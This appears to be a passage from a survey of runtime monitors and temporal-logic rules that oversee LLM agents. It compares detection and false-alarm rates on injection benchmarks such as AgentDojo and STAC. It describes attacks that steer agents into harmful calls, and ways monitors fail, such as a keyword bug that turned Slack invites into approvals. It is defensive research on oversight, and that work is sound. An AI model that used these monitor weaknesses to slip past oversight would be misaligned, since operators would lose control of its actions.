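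According to Xiao and colleagues, ProbGuard learns a model of the agent's behaviour, estimates the risk of a future breach and intervenes when the risk reaches a threshold. Suppose that, among runs similar to the five-call log in which the agent had read the budget, 70% ended in an unapproved deletion. With a threshold of 60%, ProbGuard would intervene after call 4, while the other systems would not intervene until call 5. However, it would also interrupt the 30% of runs that would have complied. A guard with bounded lookahead also acts early, but it uses a complete model of what can happen. ProbGuard uses a learned model, so its estimates may become unreliable when the agent or its tasks change.

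### Do temporal rules beat simpler ones?

Most of these tests used rules tailored to their tasks. Kekatos and colleagues evaluated general rules on runs that other researchers had recorded. They replayed the runs through MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic, without running any agents. The runs came from AgentDojo, where text in emails or other sources is meant to steer an agent into harmful actions, and from STAC, which contains 483 chains of mostly harmless-looking calls that end in a harmful one.

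Its five general rules require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device or setting. They flagged 72% of the STAC chains and 70% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on the model GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs, or 29%. In the banking tasks, they flagged 97% of the attacks but also 79% of the harmless runs, because those tasks normally involve making payments.

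Temporal logic contributed almost nothing to these results. AgentDojo runs contain no approvals, because the user sends one message at the start and cannot answer questions later. The rules therefore treated every payment as unapproved, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a simple list of risky keywords would have given the same verdicts.

History did help when the records contained it. The researchers replaced the payment rule with one that flags a payment only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account records. A similar rule for office tasks flags an email only if the recipient does not appear in earlier directory data.

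| Rule | Attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown person | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Office: any sending of data | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office: email to an unknown person | 39.2% | 10.9% |

In banking, the more specific rule nearly halved the false alarms but missed some attacks that the general rule caught. The percentages for harmless runs come from only 25 banking and 46 office runs, but the specific rule also removed 75 false alarms across 700 harmless banking runs with various models. It could not add any, because it flags a payment only if the general rule does too.

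A programmer could achieve the same by storing known people in a list, but temporal logic gives the rule a precise meaning, and existing software can check it. Four monitors, one with a machine-checked algorithm, flagged the same 347 STAC chains. A rule that examines only the current call could not distinguish known from unknown people, so temporal rules outperform such rules when the trace contains the relevant history. Even then, false alarms in 24% of harmless banking runs are too many for automatic blocking.

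ContrAgent did better on recorded AgentDojo runs with GPT-4o. It would have reduced the main attack's success rate from 48% to 11%, but would also have made one ordinary task fail. However, its rules used the benchmark's list of each task's legitimate effects, which a real operator would not have.

The rule from the five-call log remains untested on recorded attacks. Only 3 of the 483 STAC chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Approvals are rare in these attack collections, but not in agent runs generally. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before they change data, 1,039 of 1,980 runs contain the user's permission before such a change, but τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it cannot show how many attacks the rule would detect.

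### Combining several monitors

Ferrando argues that no single kind of monitor suits every rule. His system, AgenticRV, extends the approach of RV4Chatbot and sends each monitor only the information it needs. Its main test involves an agent that responds to computer incidents, with two monitors:

- A temporal monitor allows repairs only if there was an approval within the last six steps and a backup within the last three. It also blocks reports that another program has labelled secret.
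- A content monitor reads the report, checks its destination against a list and searches for a marker of secret data.

If either monitor rejects a call, AgenticRV blocks it. Seven scripted runs contained 6 unsafe and 28 safe calls:

| Active monitors | Unsafe calls that went through | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 0 |
| Temporal only | 2 | 0 |
| Content only | 2 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

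The temporal monitor missed a report to a forbidden destination and a secret report with the wrong label. The content monitor missed a repair without approval and one with an outdated approval.

The test shows that the two monitors can work together, but it gives little evidence of how often real agents would need both, because Ferrando wrote the runs to include each kind of breach and no language model took part. A single monitor with a more expressive rule language might also have been enough, since Agent-C's rules can combine the order of calls with conditions on text. The stronger argument for separate monitors is that the temporal monitor never has to receive the confidential report, and the operator can replace one monitor without rewriting the other.

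Giving each monitor less information can change what a rule means. For example, if the temporal monitor no longer receives the agent's diagnostic steps, "within the last six steps" covers a longer period, and an outdated approval may count as recent.

### When a proposition depends on the meaning of text

A monitor can determine exactly whether the agent called the deletion tool, but judging whether a report contains secrets, or whether "fine, go ahead" approves this deletion, requires interpreting text. Another program, often a language model or a keyword list, has to decide whether such a proposition is true, and it will sometimes be wrong. The temporal monitor then computes the correct verdict for an incorrect input, as it did with the mislabelled report in Ferrando's test.

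Past operators can make such an error last. If a classifier mistakes a message for approval to delete a file, "true S approve(*x*)" stays true for that file. Suppose the classifier wrongly detects an approval in 1% of messages and its errors are independent. Over 100 messages that contain no real approval, the probability of at least one false approval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A time limit reduces the damage, and a confirmation button avoids the problem because it records approval without interpreting text.

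Kekatos and colleagues found that even simple keyword matching caused mistakes. Their software treated any tool with "ack" in its name as an acknowledgement and therefore as an approval. This included tools with "Slack" in their names, so inviting a user to the messaging service Slack counted as an approval and suppressed all later alarms in that run. The mistake affected 595 calls and, together with a similar one, lowered the detection rate on AgentDojo from 70% to 62%.

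Some harm lies entirely in the text, such as the privacy leaks, misinformation and dangerous advice in R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records. The five general rules flagged only 24% of R-Judge's unsafe records, along with 16% of the safe ones. ContrAgent detected 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of the records it flagged were unsafe. Its propositions can match patterns in text, and its contracts came from R-Judge's list of risks, so the result may not carry over to other kinds of harm. Detecting the unsafe records it missed required understanding what the text meant.

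A trace may also contain text from outsiders. Kekatos and colleagues recommend that rules rely only on evidence whose source the monitor can verify. In their tests, this restriction did not reduce detection or increase false alarms.

Translating a policy into rules can also introduce errors. In a benchmark that Dantas and colleagues review, language models translated descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning in only 25–34% of cases. Wang and colleagues had a model write AgentSpec rules for a household robot. One rule, meant to prevent dangerous spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water the plants. A monitor can easily check such a rule exactly and still give verdicts the operator doesn't want.

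### One agent's policy or duties between agents

AgentSpec, Agent-C, ContrAgent and ProbGuard supervise an agent on behalf of its operator. Their rules may protect customers but do not record what the agent owes any particular customer or another agent. ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment, and Xiao and colleagues leave contracts spanning several agents to future work.

A ContrAgent contract resembles a conditional commitment, since the agent must do something only if its environment meets certain conditions. But it doesn't specify a creditor and, like other temporal formulas, has no built-in rules for release, transfer or cancellation.

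AgenticRV comes closer to monitoring duties between agents. It can record the messages, task requests and status updates that agents exchange through A2A, a standard protocol for agent communication, so it could supply a lifecycle monitor with the events that create and discharge commitments. However, it has no access to the other agent's internal workings, and Ferrando's tests of A2A check only whether the system forwards or blocks messages correctly.

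RV4JaCa already monitors a simple duty between agents, because one of its rules requires an agent to answer another's question. However, RV4JaCa relies on a shared platform. If a merchant's and a customer's agents belonged to different firms, the customer's monitor could record the merchant's promise to ship, but it would need a delivery notice or a message from the merchant to check whether the promise was kept.
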